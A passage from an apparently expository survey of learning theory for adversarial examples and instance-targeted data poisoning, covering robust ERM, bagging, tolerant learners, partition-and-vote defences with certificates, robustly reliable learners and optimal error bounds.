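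In general, proper learners cannot avoid the log k factor. The 2019 construction for n = 8 has 24 inputs, and each input's perturbation set contains 245,157 private points, one for every hypothesis that fails on that input. So k is about 245,000, and although the VC dimension is 1, every proper learner can have an expected robust risk of 1/4 after eight examples. The number of private points grows roughly as 6.75^n, so the sample size at which proper learners fail grows in proportion to log k. Bagging avoids the log k factor, but it takes on the order of d* runs of RERM instead of one.

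For halfspaces attacked within a norm ball, even infinite perturbation sets hardly matter. Suppose a halfspace labels x as 1 when w·x > c, with w scaled so that moving x by γ can change w·x by γ and no more. Let s be +1 for an example with the label 1 and −1 for an example with the label 0. Apart from ties, the halfspace makes a robust error exactly when

s·(w·x − c) ≤ γ

The left side is a linear function of the p + 1 numbers in (s·x, s), where p is the number of input dimensions. The robust loss class therefore has a VC dimension of at most p + 2, the VC dimension of halfspaces in p + 1 dimensions. The original class has a VC dimension of d = p + 1, so RERM needs about as much data as ordinary ERM. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning*, cite a theorem of Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal for the same conclusion.

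Convex classes of real-valued functions are properly learnable under attack, a result that Raman and colleagues attribute to Attias and Hanneke (2023). A class is convex if every weighted average of its members is also a member, as is true of the linear functions w·x + c. A learner can therefore combine predictors by averaging, the natural counterpart of voting for real-valued predictors, without leaving the class. Binary classifiers don't have this advantage, because the average of two different classifiers outputs 1/2 wherever they disagree.

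A proper learner can also succeed if it knows which inputs can occur. According to Raman and colleagues, Attias, Hanneke and Mansour proved in 2022 that a finite VC dimension is then enough. In the 2019 construction, such a learner could pick the hypothesis whose errors all lie near inputs that never occur. Unlabelled examples, which are often easy to collect, can supply some of this knowledge.

### Losses between the average and the worst case

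Another way to make proper learning possible is to measure robustness less strictly. Raman and colleagues draw a perturbation at random from a fixed distribution, such as the uniform distribution on a ball, and let s be the probability that the predictor gets it wrong. They then compare several losses that depend on s:

- **Average loss:** s itself.
- **Ramp loss:** s/ρ, capped at 1, so that it rises steadily until a share ρ of the perturbations is wrong.
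- **Threshold loss:** 0 if s is at most ρ, and 1 otherwise.

Proper learners can fail with the threshold loss, but minimising the training loss works for the other two. For any loss whose slope has a finite limit L, the number of examples it needs is at most of order

(d·L²·log(L/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε²

To prove this, Raman and colleagues consider one random rule at a time, such as moving every patient a certain distance to the left. With the rule fixed, the problem is ordinary classification on shifted inputs, and d controls the gap between training error and true error. Averaging over all the rules does not widen the gap, and applying the loss to the average widens it by a factor of at most order L.

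The ramp loss has L = 1/ρ, so reducing ρ from 10% to 1% raises the bound at least a hundredfold. As ρ approaches 0, the ramp loss approaches the worst-case loss and the bound grows to infinity, which is consistent with the failure of proper learners under the worst-case loss.

The threshold loss jumps from 0 to 1, so no finite L exists. A proper learner can still succeed if it minimises the training loss at a strict threshold ρ* and its guarantee uses a looser threshold ρ. A ramp that climbs from 0 at ρ* to 1 at ρ lies between the two threshold losses, so the learner's true loss at ρ is at most its true ramp loss. With enough examples, the true ramp loss is close to the training ramp loss, which is at most the training loss at ρ*. The number of examples needed grows as d/(ρ − ρ*)², up to logarithmic factors.

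A similar argument gives a guarantee for RERM itself, where a hypothesis counts as failing on an example if it misclassifies more than a share ρ of the perturbations. With order d/(ρ²ε²) examples, up to logarithms, RERM returns a hypothesis whose probability of failing exceeds the best robust risk in the class by at most ε. This holds for any fixed distribution over perturbations, so it covers many kinds of random noise, but it is a weak guarantee against an attacker. In the 2019 class, each hypothesis errs at only finitely many points in any ball, so a uniformly random perturbation almost never causes an error, but an attacker who knows where the private points are can still cause one.

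### Tolerance in the attack radius

With tolerance, the attacker can still move an input by at most r, but the learner only has to match the best robust risk that the class achieves at radius (1 + α)r, where α is the tolerance. With α = 10%, the clinic's learner faces an attacker who can move patients by up to r, but it only has to match the best line's risk against an attacker who can move them by up to 1.1r.

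Proper learners can still fail, but smoothing the output of a single RERM run is enough. In the realizable setting, Ashtiani and colleagues run RERM with the larger radius to get a hypothesis h. They then give each test input z the label that h assigns to most of the ball of radius αr around z.

Suppose the resulting predictor is wrong at some z within r of x. Then h is wrong on at least half of the small ball around z. This ball lies inside the ball of radius (1 + α)r around x and fills a share (α/(1 + α))^p of it. By standard VC theory, the large ball contains a finite set of points, on the order of d·(1 + 1/α)^p, that includes at least one point from every region where a member of the class outputs a single label and whose volume is at least half the small ball's. So h is wrong at one or more of those points.

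Every robust error of the final predictor therefore corresponds to a robust error of h against an attacker with finitely many options, and RERM can deal with that attacker. The learner never needs to find the finite set, which appears only in the proof. Using its size as k in the bound for finite perturbation sets gives a sample size of order

(d·(log d + p·log(1 + 1/α)) + log(1/δ)) / ε

up to further logarithms. An earlier tolerant learner also had a linear dependence on d, but it relied on a complicated compression scheme, and a simpler method by Bhattacharjee and colleagues needed extra assumptions about the class. Raman and colleagues give one such assumption under which RERM needs no correction at all. Roughly, whenever a hypothesis errs at a perturbation, it must also err throughout some small ball that contains it. Halfspaces satisfy this, but hypotheses with isolated private errors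 do not.

Ashtiani and colleagues call their learner "almost proper" because its output is similar to a hypothesis h in the class. Training takes place inside the class, and only the smoothing step leaves it. For the agnostic setting, they replace smoothing with a fine grid and give each input the label that h assigns to the nearest grid point. This shifts the decision boundary of h slightly, to run along the edges of the grid cells.

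The term is informal, and how far the learner leaves the class depends on the problem. Smoothing a half-plane over discs doesn't change it, because most of a disc lies on the same side of the line as its centre. In the block of the 2019 class that matches the data, smoothing changes a hypothesis at only a few points in the relevant balls. The result is close to the class but outside it, and the robust risk can fall from 1/2 to 0.

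The dependence on p makes the bound large for images. With 150,528 numbers per image and α = 10%, p·log₂(1 + 1/α) is about 521,000, and the bound multiplies this by d. Montasser points out that the linear bound for bagging, of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε, contains neither p nor α. Bagging also requires no tolerance, so it competes with the best hypothesis at the attacker's actual radius. The tolerant learner still takes less computing time, because it runs RERM only once.

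### Problems that no learner can solve

When the VC dimension is infinite, robust learning can be easy or impossible. One easy case, described earlier, is the class of all predictors with an attacker who can replace any input with any other, where one example is enough. In 2022 Montasser and colleagues gave a less extreme example, in which inputs have infinitely many coordinates and the class contains every halfspace whose boundary passes through the origin. The attacker can change every coordinate except the first q. A halfspace that gives any weight to the coordinates the attacker can change makes a robust error on every example, because the attacker can push w·x as far as needed in either direction. The learner can therefore ignore those coordinates, and on the order of q examples are enough for any fixed accuracy.

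To construct an impossible problem, suppose the clinic's potential patients come in infinitely many pairs, xᵢ and xᵢ′. The members of each pair are exactly 2γ apart, so their discs of radius γ touch at a single point zᵢ, and discs from different pairs never meet. Every hypothesis labels the disc around xᵢ as 1 and the disc around xᵢ′ as 0, except at zᵢ, where it may use either label. The class contains a hypothesis for every combination of labels on the points zᵢ.

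Suppose that only one member of each pair ever visits the clinic. The hypothesis that gives each zᵢ the label of the member who visits has a robust risk of 0. But if a pair is missing from the training data, the learner cannot know which member visits, so whichever label it gives zᵢ is wrong with probability 1/2. With 1,000 equally likely pairs and 100 examples, at least 900 pairs are missing, so the expected robust risk is at least 45%. The same problem arises with any larger sample if there are enough pairs, and an improper learner does not avoid it. The diagnoses are never in doubt, so a learner that knew which patients can occur would need no labels.

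Montasser and colleagues generalised this kind of example in 2019 with the robust shattering dimension. A class robustly shatters the points z₁, …, z_m if two conditions hold:

- Each zᵢ is a possible perturbation of two inputs, xᵢ⁺ and xᵢ⁻.
- For every pattern of m labels, a single hypothesis labels all of U(xᵢ⁺) as 1 wherever the pattern has a 1, and all of U(xᵢ⁻) as 0 wherever it has a 0.

The robust shattering dimension is the largest such m. It is at most d, and equals d when there is no attacker. Every learner needs at least order (m + log(1/δ))/ε examples, by the same reasoning as for the touching discs. If the dimension is infinite, as it is for the discs, no learner succeeds.

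The robust shattering dimension reflects the difficulty of learning the touching discs because it allows the two labels of zᵢ to come from different inputs. A simpler definition would count the inputs whose entire perturbation sets the class can label in every pattern. That number is 0 for the touching discs, because no hypothesis labels the whole disc around xᵢ as 0, even though the problem is unlearnable. A finite robust shattering dimension is necessary for learning, but Montasser and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that it is not sufficient.

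### Learners that use U only near the training data

RERM, the 2019 boosting algorithm and bagging use only the perturbation sets of the training inputs. Montasser and colleagues call such learners local and proved that they can be far from optimal. Their example has infinitely many groups of three points, aᵢ, bᵢ and zᵢ. Every hypothesis labels aᵢ as 1 and bᵢ as 0, and the class includes every possible labelling of the points zᵢ. The attacker can turn exactly one of aᵢ and bᵢ into zᵢ, and a separate coin toss for each group decides which.

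A learner that knows U everywhere needs no training data. For each group, it looks up which of the two inputs the attacker can turn into zᵢ and gives zᵢ the label of that input. The resulting predictor has a robust risk of 0 and belongs to the class. RERM can therefore fail on a problem that a proper learner solves.

Suppose a local learner receives m examples from 3m equally likely groups. It sees at most a third of the groups and must guess the label of zᵢ in the rest. On average, half of these guesses are wrong, and each wrong guess causes a robust error on one of the group's two natural inputs. The expected robust risk is therefore at least 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/6, for any m.

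The infinite version has infinite VC dimension, so it does not contradict the guarantee for bagging. With 3,000 groups, d is 3,000 and bagging succeeds given enough data. But every local learner can still have an expected robust risk of 1/6 after 1,000 examples, whereas a learner that knows U needs no examples. So a bound that is optimal in the worst case for a given d can greatly overestimate how much data is needed against a particular attacker.

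Adversarial training is also local, because it perturbs only the training examples. Randomised smoothing, a practical defence, is not local, because it takes a vote over a network's predictions on random perturbations of the test input. The batch learner from 2021 is not local either, because it uses the perturbation sets of possible test inputs.

### A near-optimal learner for every attacker

Montasser and colleagues also constructed a learner that is close to the best possible for every class and every choice of perturbation sets. It extends Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth's 1994 method for ordinary classification, which is based on the one-inclusion graph.

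The original method takes n − 1 training inputs and one test input, and draws a vertex for each way that the class can label all n. An edge joins two labellings that differ on a single input. The method directs every edge so that at most d edges leave any vertex, which is always possible. If the training labels allow both labels for the test input, an edge joins the two corresponding vertices, and the method predicts the label at the vertex the edge points to. It makes a mistake only if this edge leaves the vertex with the true labels. At most d edges leave that vertex, so the method makes at most d mistakes when each of the n inputs is used in turn as the test input. Its expected error is therefore at most d/n.

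This argument fails under attack because the graph depends on the test input. Two perturbations of the same patient can produce different graphs and therefore different predictions. The 2022 learner instead uses a global one-inclusion graph, which it can build before seeing any data. The vertices are all the labelled datasets of size n that some hypothesis fits with no robust error. Two datasets share an edge if they have n − 1 examples in common and their remaining examples, (x, 1) and (x′, 0), have a common perturbation z.

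Given the n − 1 common examples and z, the learner cannot determine whether the original input was x or x′, so it uses the directions of the edges to choose a label. If several pairs x and x′ are compatible with z, the learner looks for a dataset that every relevant edge points towards and predicts the label of that dataset's extra example. Two such datasets cannot have extra examples with opposite labels, because the edge between them would have to point both ways.

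If the learner trained on n − 1 of a dataset's n examples, an attacker could exploit the remaining example only if it has at least one outgoing edge. If no dataset has more than q examples with outgoing edges, the learner's expected robust risk is at most q/n. The learner chooses the edge directions that make the largest number of such examples in any dataset as small as possible.

The graph learner is nearly optimal because any other learner's predictions can also be used to direct the edges, with each edge pointing to the dataset whose extra example that learner is more likely to get right at z. If that learner has a low robust risk, these directions give low counts, and the best directions give counts at least as low. With 2n − 1 examples, the graph learner's worst expected robust risk is at most four times the lowest that any learner can guarantee with n examples.

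The graph also gives an exact test of learnability. Let D be the largest n for which some finite part of the graph has the following property: however one directs the edges, some dataset has at least n/3 examples with outgoing edges. Montasser and colleagues proved that a robust learner exists if and only if D is finite, and that the number of examples needed in the realizable setting is at least of order D/ε and at most of order

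(D·log²(D/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε

For the touching discs, D is infinite. Any n pairs give 2^n datasets that contain one patient from each pair. Replacing a patient with the other member of the pair gives another of these datasets, so each dataset has n edges and there are n·2^(n−1) edges in total. Each edge leaves one of its two ends, so the datasets have n/2 outgoing edges on average, whatever the directions, which is more than n/3 for every n. In the example with groups of three points, by contrast, the graph has no edges, because the attacker can reach each zᵢ from only one of the two labelled inputs.

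Nobody can run this learner in general, because the graph may be infinite. D is also hard to calculate, and Montasser and colleagues conjectured that a simpler quantity would work just as well. That quantity is the largest n for which there is a finite part of the graph in which every example in every dataset has an edge. Calculating it doesn't require assigning directions to the edges, and it equals the VC dimension when there is no attacker.

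In 2022 the best general bound on D was order d·d*, up to logarithms, which can be exponential in d. Montasser and colleagues conjectured that order d was enough, and Montasser proved this in 2026 using the leave-one-out bound for bagging. Suppose each edge points to the dataset that agrees with the bagged vote trained on the n − 1 common examples. An example then has an outgoing edge only if the vote makes a robust error when that example is left out. This happens for at most order d examples in any dataset, which is fewer than n/3 once n is a large enough multiple of d. Hanneke and Shaeiri's version of the leave-one-out bound gives fewer than 60d errors, so D is less than 180d.

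## Partitioning and voting against targeted poisoning

The learners discussed so far trained on clean data and faced an attacker at test time. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021) instead studied instance-targeted poisoning, in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*. Their main result also uses an improper learner, a majority vote over predictors trained on separate parts of the data.

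### An attacker with one test input in mind

In a b-replacing attack, the attacker sees the n training examples and the test example (x, y), replaces up to b of the training examples with any others, and can reorder the set. The learner trains on the altered set S′ and labels x without knowing that x is the target.

Changing two examples can be enough to make ERM misclassify a chosen patient. Suppose the points for the clinic's patients are spread uniformly at random around a circle and every patient is healthy. After 10,000 clean records, ERM returns a line that cuts off, at most, the empty arc between two neighbouring records. Even if it always picks the longest such arc, its average error is only about 0.1%. The attacker picks a patient x and changes the diagnosis of the nearest record on each side of x to "sick". A line that fits the altered data must have those two records on the sick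 side and all the others on the healthy side, so it also puts the short arc between them, including x, on the sick side. The attack works on any patient. Gao and colleagues use a similar arrangement, with two circles, to study attackers who control a fixed fraction of the data.

Every line that ERM returns here is accurate on average, because it errs only on one short arc. The attack succeeds because the attacker can choose the arc. Gao and colleagues therefore define risk as a property of the learner, not of a single hypothesis. If L is the learner and r stands for its random bits, the targeted risk on a training set S is

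targeted risk = Pr over (x, y) [ L_r(S′)(x) ≠ y for at least one S′ within b replacements of S ]

Targeted risk is defined for a fixed input while the training set varies, and the hypothesis with it, unlike robust risk, where the input varies and the hypothesis is fixed. On the circle with b = 2, ERM has a targeted risk of 1.

The formula assumes a strong attacker, who knows r and therefore knows, for example, which records a randomised learner will sample. A weak attacker doesn't know r and has to choose one S′ that works well on average over the learner's random choices:

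weak targeted risk = average over (x, y) of the maximum over S′ of Pr over r [ L_r(S′)(x) ≠ y ]

### Training on one random subsample

Against a weak attacker, the learner only needs to hide which examples it uses. It draws k = √(n/b) examples at random and runs an ordinary PAC learner on them. With n = 10,000 training examples, b = 4 of them poisoned, k is 50. Each poisoned example is in the subsample with probability 50/10,000, so the probability that the subsample contains any of the four is at most 2%. In general, this probability is at most k·b/n = √(b/n). If the subsample contains no poisoned examples, the learner has trained on clean random examples, so in this case the attack can raise the probability of an error on any test input by at most two percentage points.

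A larger subsample produces a better predictor but is more likely to contain a poisoned example. If b is a vanishing fraction of n, written b = o(n), then with k = √(n/b) the subsample grows without limit and the probability that it contains a poisoned example falls to zero. Every PAC-learnable class therefore stays learnable under weak attacks of this size. If the ordinary learner is proper, the new one is too.

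The method needs far more data than ordinary learning. If the ordinary learner needs m examples, subsampling requires n/b to be at least m², and also at least 4/δ² for a failure probability of δ. With m = 50 and b = 4, n must be at least 10,000 examples. If b instead grows as √n, n must be at least m⁴, or 6.25 million.

Subsampling fails against an attacker who knows which 50 records on the circle the learner will draw. The attacker can change the nearest one on each side of x, and the resulting line is wrong on x. Subsampling also provides no certificate. The 2% is an average over all the draws the learner might have made, whereas a certificate concerns the one prediction it issued, which may depend entirely on two of the 50 records.

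Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) proved in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* that any guarantee against weak attackers is also achievable against strong ones. The converted learner draws one random number r between 0 and 1, and labels x as 1 if r is at most the probability that the original learner would label it 1. For subsampling, this probability is the share of all possible 50-example subsamples that lead to the label 1. If the correct label is 1, the attacker wants this share to be as low as possible whatever r is, so knowing r doesn't change which S′ is best for the attacker.

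This conversion outputs a vote over subsamples with a random cut-off, so the result can lie outside the class even if the original learner is proper. The conversion is also impractical here, because 10,000 records have far too many subsamples of size 50 to train on all of them.

### Splitting the data and voting

Gao and colleagues need only t = √(bn) training runs. They split the whole training set into t parts of √(n/b) examples, train a predictor on each part and output the majority vote. With n = 10,000 and b = 4, this gives 200 parts of 50 examples.

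Suppose for now that the attacker cannot reorder the data, so the first 50 examples always form the first part, the next 50 form the second, and so on. Four replacements can then change at most four parts, or 2% of the voters. If the training algorithm is deterministic, strong attackers have no advantage over weak ones, because there are no random bits for them to know.

A counting argument bounds the targeted risk. For the vote to fail on a test example, at least 100 of the 200 voters must be wrong. At most four of these trained on poisoned parts, so at least 96 are wrong for reasons unrelated to the attack. Let p be the average error of the voters on clean data. The share of test examples on which 96 or more of the 200 voters are wrong can be at most p/0.48, since otherwise the average error would exceed p. With p = 5%, the targeted risk is at most 10.4%. In general,

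targeted risk ≤ p / (1/2 − b/t)

When b = o(n), the share b/t = √(b/n) goes to zero. The parts also grow without limit, so p goes to zero. Gao and colleagues conclude that every PAC-learnable class has an improper learner that withstands strong attackers with a budget b = o(n). If b ≤ n^(1−c) for some constant c > 0, the conversion also preserves polynomial sample size and running time.

In the circle example, suppose each of the 200 voters makes the worst choice that fits its 50 clean records and cuts off the longest empty arc, which covers about 9% of the circle on average. About 18 voters are then wrong on a typical patient. Changing the two records nearest the patient adds at most two more, so the vote is still right by a wide margin. ERM on all 10,000 records is far more accurate without an attack, but the same two changes make it fail on any patient the attacker chooses.

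### Certificates from the margin of the vote

The same counting produces a certificate for each prediction. Suppose 150 voters label a patient healthy and 50 label the patient sick. After 49 replacements, at least 101 voters still label the patient healthy and at most 99 label the patient sick. A 50th replacement could create a tie, so the certificate is 49. In general, the certificate is the largest whole number below half the margin between the two counts, so with 200 parts it cannot exceed 99.

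The value b = 4 was used only to choose the number of parts, so a certificate can be much larger than b. The certificate also holds for every training set and any deterministic training algorithm. Only the bound on the targeted risk requires clean data drawn at random and voters that are accurate on average.

The learner computes the certificate from data that may already be poisoned, but the certificate is still useful, as Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) explain in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*. If the attacker replaced at most 49 records, the original data are within 49 replacements of the data the learner received, so training on the original data would have led to the same prediction.

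Hanneke and colleagues also define an optimal certificate, the largest number of replacements that can never change the prediction. Computing it may require checking infinitely many altered training sets, but counting the votes gives a lower bound. The true number can be higher because a voter trained on a poisoned example does not always change its vote.

Gao and colleagues measure accuracy and certificates together using certified correctness at level b, the probability that a random test example gets the correct label with a certificate of at least b. They prove that partitioning brings this probability to at least 1 − ε when n is large enough, by showing that at least two thirds of the voters are right on all but a fraction ε of test examples. Such a majority gives a certificate of about t/6, or 33 for 200 parts.

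Splitting the training data into smaller parts gives more voters and allows larger certificates, until each voter has too little data to be accurate. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that this limit applies to every defence: if even the most data-efficient learner needs m clean examples to predict accurately, then a defence trained on n examples can tolerate only about n/m poisoned ones. If the conjecture holds, partitioning with the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

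### When the attacker can reorder the data

Splitting by position fails if the order can change. Suppose the attacker deletes the first of the 10,000 records and adds a new one at the end. Every other record moves up one place, so the first record of each later part moves into the part before it, and this single replacement changes all 200 parts.

The remedy is to assign each example to a part by its content. A hash function turns each example into a number that looks random but is always the same for that example, and this number determines the part. The method comes from *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), which also sorts the examples within each part and fixes the random seeds, so that each voter depends only on the contents of its part.

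Gao and colleagues adapt the method so that they can also prove a bound on the error. If the data contain many copies of one example, a plain hash sends them all to the same part, which then no longer resembles a random sample. The adapted method therefore hashes each example together with the number of identical copies before it. A random key selects the hash function. An attacker who knows the key can choose which parts to poison, but cannot poison more parts than an attacker who doesn't know it.

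Hashing also makes the parts unequal in size, so the learner ignores those with too few examples. The proof accounts for this loosely. With n = 10,000 and b = 4, it uses 800 parts and shows only that, with high probability, at least 200 of them contain three or more examples. As a result, the sample bound has a constant factor of 576.

A replacement can now affect two parts, because the old example leaves one and the new example may enter another. Levine and Feizi therefore count a replacement as two changes, a removal and an insertion. Gao and colleagues count only one affected part per replacement even with hashing, which makes their certificate too large. For example, if three voters all agree, their formula gives a certificate of 1, but a single replacement could change two votes and reverse the prediction.

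For the vote of 150 to 50, 24 replacements can change at most 48 votes, which leaves a majority of at least 102 to 98. A 25th could cause a tie, so the certificate falls from 49 to 24. The theorem for b = o(n) still holds, because replacing b with 2b in the proof changes only the constants.

| Change to the training data | How the learner chooses the part | Parts that one change can affect | Certificate for 150 to 50 |
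|---|---|---|---|
| Replace an example, order fixed | Position | 1 | 49 |
| Add or remove an example | Hash of the whole example | 1 | 49 |
| Replace an example | Hash of the whole example | 2 | 24 |
| Flip a label | Hash of the whole example | 2 | 24 |
| Flip a label | Hash of the input only | 1 | 49 |

The last row shows that the learner can avoid the loss if the attacker can only change labels. When the hash ignores the label, an example with a flipped label stays in its part.

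*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) states the general condition that the part an item belongs to must not depend on any other item the attacker can change. The items need not be independent, so the method also works for the links in a network. If the learner assigns each link by hashing the features of the two nodes it connects, adding or deleting a link affects one part, and modifying a link affects two.

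### Two reasons why a vote is hard to change

Voting helps against both adversarial examples and poisoning because the attacker has to change about half of the votes, which is difficult for a different reason in each case. In Montasser's proof for bagging, any one perturbation of a typical test input fools only a few of the voters. With partitioning, any one poisoned example affects only one or two voters.

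The claim about perturbations is statistical. It relies on RERM, a finite VC dimension and clean random data, and it can fail on a small share of test inputs. The claim about poisoned examples holds for every test input and every training set, because it follows directly from how the learner divides the data. It does not guarantee that the voters are right, so the bound on targeted risk also depends on their average error p.

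In both arguments, a single run, whether of RERM or of training on one random subsample, is reliable against an attacker who must choose one change to use against many possible runs, but not against an attacker who sees that particular run. Voting removes this advantage because one change must then work against about half of the runs.

Neither method automatically provides the other's protection. In Montasser's algorithm, an example from the first quarter of the training set appears in about 63% of the resamples. Poisoning that example may change most of the voters, so counting affected voters gives no certificate. Partitioning with ordinary ERM offers no protection at test time, because ERM does not use U(x) and all 200 voters may mislabel the same perturbed input.

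A learner could use both arguments by running RERM on disjoint parts of the training data. On clean data the parts are independent random samples, so Montasser's result about populations of runs applies to the voters, and a poisoned example still affects at most two voters. The learner would need at least on the order of d* parts, which leaves less data for each voter. Neither of the two proofs would follow from the other.

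No known reduction turns a guarantee against adversarial examples into one against data poisoning, or the reverse. Gao and colleagues remark only that their use of an improper learner is reminiscent of the 2019 result on adversarial examples, and Montasser calls work on poisoning a complementary line of research. The results also differ in strength, because Gao and colleagues did not show that proper learners must fail.

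### Stable predictions and correct predictions

A certificate from a vote guarantees that a limited attack could not have changed the prediction, but the prediction may still be wrong. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* with a learner that labels every input negative, whatever the training data contain. No attack can change its output, so it can issue certificates of any size. At a clinic where 5% of patients are sick, it would label every patient healthy with the largest possible certificate, and be wrong about that 5%.

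Averages over many patients do expose this learner. Its certified correctness is 95% at this clinic but would be 0% at a clinic where everyone is sick, so it doesn't meet Gao and colleagues' standard for learning. Hanneke and colleagues make the same point with an inequality. A learner's instability is the share of test inputs on which an attack can change its prediction. Its targeted risk is at least the larger of its ordinary error and its instability, and at most their sum. A stable learner with a high ordinary error therefore has a high targeted risk. But a doctor who sees one prediction with a certificate of 49 still cannot tell from the certificate whether the prediction is correct.

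Balcan and colleagues define a robustly reliable learner, which gives a corruption level with each label it predicts. The label is guaranteed to be correct if the true labelling rule belongs to the hypothesis class and the attacker changed no more of the data than that level allows. The learner may abstain if it cannot guarantee anything.

Their algorithm compares the best hypotheses for each label. Suppose the best line that labels a patient healthy makes 6 errors on the training records, and the best line that labels the patient sick makes 31. If the attacker changed at most 30 records, the true line makes at most 30 errors on the training records, so it cannot label the patient sick. "Healthy" is therefore correct, with a level of 30 records. If the best lines for the two labels make the same number of errors, the learner abstains.

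To find the two minimums, the learner runs ERM twice for each test input, adding n + 1 copies of the input with one label in the first run and with the other label in the second. The copies force ERM to choose a hypothesis that gives the input the added label. When the learner doesn't abstain, it gives the same label as plain ERM, so these certificates don't require voting or predictions from outside the class.

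No robustly reliable learner can certify more test inputs at a given level b. Suppose another line h′ disagrees with the true line on the patient's label and on 2b training records. An attacker can change b of those records to match h′. The resulting data are b changes away from both a clean set labelled by the true line and a clean set labelled by h′. Any answer would be wrong in one of these cases, so the learner cannot certify one at level b.

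How often this happens depends on the class and the data. For linear separators through the origin and inputs uniform in a nine-dimensional ball, Balcan and colleagues calculate that the learner can certify more than 80% of inputs when 1% of a large training set is poisoned. On the circle, it must abstain on every new patient, even if nobody has changed any records, because one line that fits the data perfectly labels everyone healthy and another cuts off only the empty arc around the new patient. The vote over 200 parts can still issue stability certificates of around 80 there when the order is fixed, because about 182 voters give a typical patient the same label.

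*Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* (Blum and Saless, 2024) addresses this problem, which affects any class flexible enough to fit the data in conflicting ways. Blum and Saless add a measure of how complex or unnatural each hypothesis is. Given a limit b on the number of poisoned examples, their learner finds the simplest hypothesis with at most b training errors and outputs its label. It also reports the complexity of the simplest hypothesis that makes at most b errors and gives the opposite label. The prediction is correct if the true rule is simpler than this second hypothesis.

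Under one possible measure, a hypothesis is more complex the closer its boundary passes to the test input. On the circle, if b is small, any line that labels the new patient sick and makes at most b errors must pass very close to that patient. The learner can then certify "healthy" if it assumes that the true line does not pass so close.

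## Optimal error under poisoning and the cost of staying proper

With partitioning, the targeted risk approaches zero as the training set size n grows, provided that the number of poisoned examples b grows more slowly than n. But an attacker who can write 1% of a clinic's records may still write 1% of them when the clinic has ten times as many. In that case η = b/n stays constant, and more data may not help.

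### Two circles and a flipped arc

Gao and colleagues proved a negative result about halfspaces that applies to any learner, proper or improper, whose error on clean data goes to zero for every distribution that some halfspace fits perfectly. However small the constant η is, there is a distribution on which an attacker who only flips labels can push the learner's targeted risk as close to 1 as desired, once n is large enough.

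The inputs lie on two horizontal circles in three-dimensional space, one at height 1 and the other at height −1. Half of the data is spread evenly around each circle. Points on the upper circle are labelled 1 and those on the lower circle 0. The boundary of every halfspace passes through the origin, and the horizontal plane through the origin separates the two labels perfectly.

To attack a point x, the attacker flips the labels of all training examples on a short arc around x and on that arc's reflection through the origin. A tilted plane through the ends of both arcs fits the altered data perfectly, so the data look like an unpoisoned sample from a slightly different problem. Each arc contains a fraction η/3 of the data, so the attacker almost always stays within budget. With η = 1%, each arc covers 2.4 degrees of its circle.

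A proper learner cannot resist this attack. If its halfspace still gives x the old label, it must also give that label to at least half of each arc, so its error on the altered problem is at least η/3. With enough data, a learner that is accurate on every realizable distribution has a smaller error than this, so it cannot keep the old label at x.

An improper learner might accept the flipped labels along the arc and restore the old label only at the exact centre, which adds nothing to its average error. The attacker therefore shifts the arc at random, so that x is equally likely to be anywhere on it. The learner can then protect x only by restoring the old label on much of the arc, which makes it inaccurate on the altered problem.

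Suppose the learner's error on that problem is at most ση/6 with probability at least 1 − σ/2. The learner then restores the old label on at most a fraction σ/2 of the arc, so the attack fails with probability at most about σ. When η and σ are both 1%, the learner's error is below 0.0017%, and for at least 90% of training sets the attacker can cause an error on at least 90% of test points.

### The optimal rate in the realizable setting

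Hanneke and colleagues found that the best possible guarantee for a constant η is a targeted risk of order dη, which a deterministic improper learner achieves. If the attacker cannot reorder the examples, the learner again splits the data, this time into about 7ηn separate parts of at least 1/(7η) examples each. It trains the one-inclusion graph algorithm on each part and takes a vote.

With a million examples and η = 0.1%, there are 7,000 parts of about 143 examples each. The attacker's 1,000 changes affect at most a seventh of the voters. In general, rounding can raise this bound to a sixth. If fewer than a sixth of the voters would have been wrong without the attack, fewer than a third are wrong after it, so the vote is still correct.

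The one-inclusion graph algorithm has an expected error of at most d/(m + 1) after m examples, which is at most 7ηd here. By Markov's inequality, the probability that at least a sixth of the clean voters are wrong on a random test example is at most six times that. So

targeted risk ≤ 42 · η · d

For d = 3, this is 12.6% at η = 0.1% and about 1.3% at η = 0.01%.

The improvement over the partition learner of Gao and colleagues comes from using larger parts. Their parts would have √(n/b) examples each, which is only 32 at η = 0.1%. The attacker could then affect just 3% of the voters, which is more protection than a majority vote needs, and each voter would be less accurate because it learns from so few examples.

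When fewer than a third of the 7,000 voters are wrong, the vote also certifies its prediction against at least 1,166 replacements, more than the attacker's budget of 1,000.

For the lower bound, Hanneke and colleagues take d inputs that the class shatters. They give d − 1 of them probability η/2 each, assign the remaining probability to the last input, and pick the labels by tossing coins. Each rare input appears ηn/2 times on average in the training data, so with probability at least 1/2 it appears at most ηn times. The attacker can then relabel every copy, which leaves the learner with no reliable evidence about that input's label. The probability that the test example is one of the rare inputs is (d − 1)η/2, so the risk is of order dη. More data does not help, because the attacker's budget grows as fast as the number of copies.

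The exact lower bound is ηd/32, capped at 1%, and it also holds for randomised learners. The upper bound, 42ηd, is more than 1,300 times larger, and Hanneke and colleagues left open how far this gap can be closed.

The factor d arises because the attacker knows the test input. Without that knowledge, an attacker who replaces a fraction η of the data can raise the error of ERM to only about 2η, whatever d is, as Blanc notes in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026). This attacker has to divide the replaced examples among all the inputs, and there are only enough to relabel about two of the rare ones. A targeted attacker can use them all on the test input, so all d − 1 rare inputs are vulnerable.

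### Why the two results are compatible

For halfspaces on the two circles, d = 3. At η = 0.01%, the upper bound therefore guarantees a targeted risk of at most about 1.3%, while the theorem of Gao and colleagues, which covers different learners, gives a risk close to 1.

| Learner | Distribution | Targeted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Any learner whose clean error goes to zero on every realizable distribution | Two circles | Close to 1 for large n |
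| A vote designed for a known η | Any realizable distribution | At most 42ηd |
| Any learner | One common input and d − 1 inputs of probability η/2 | At least ηd/32, up to 1% |

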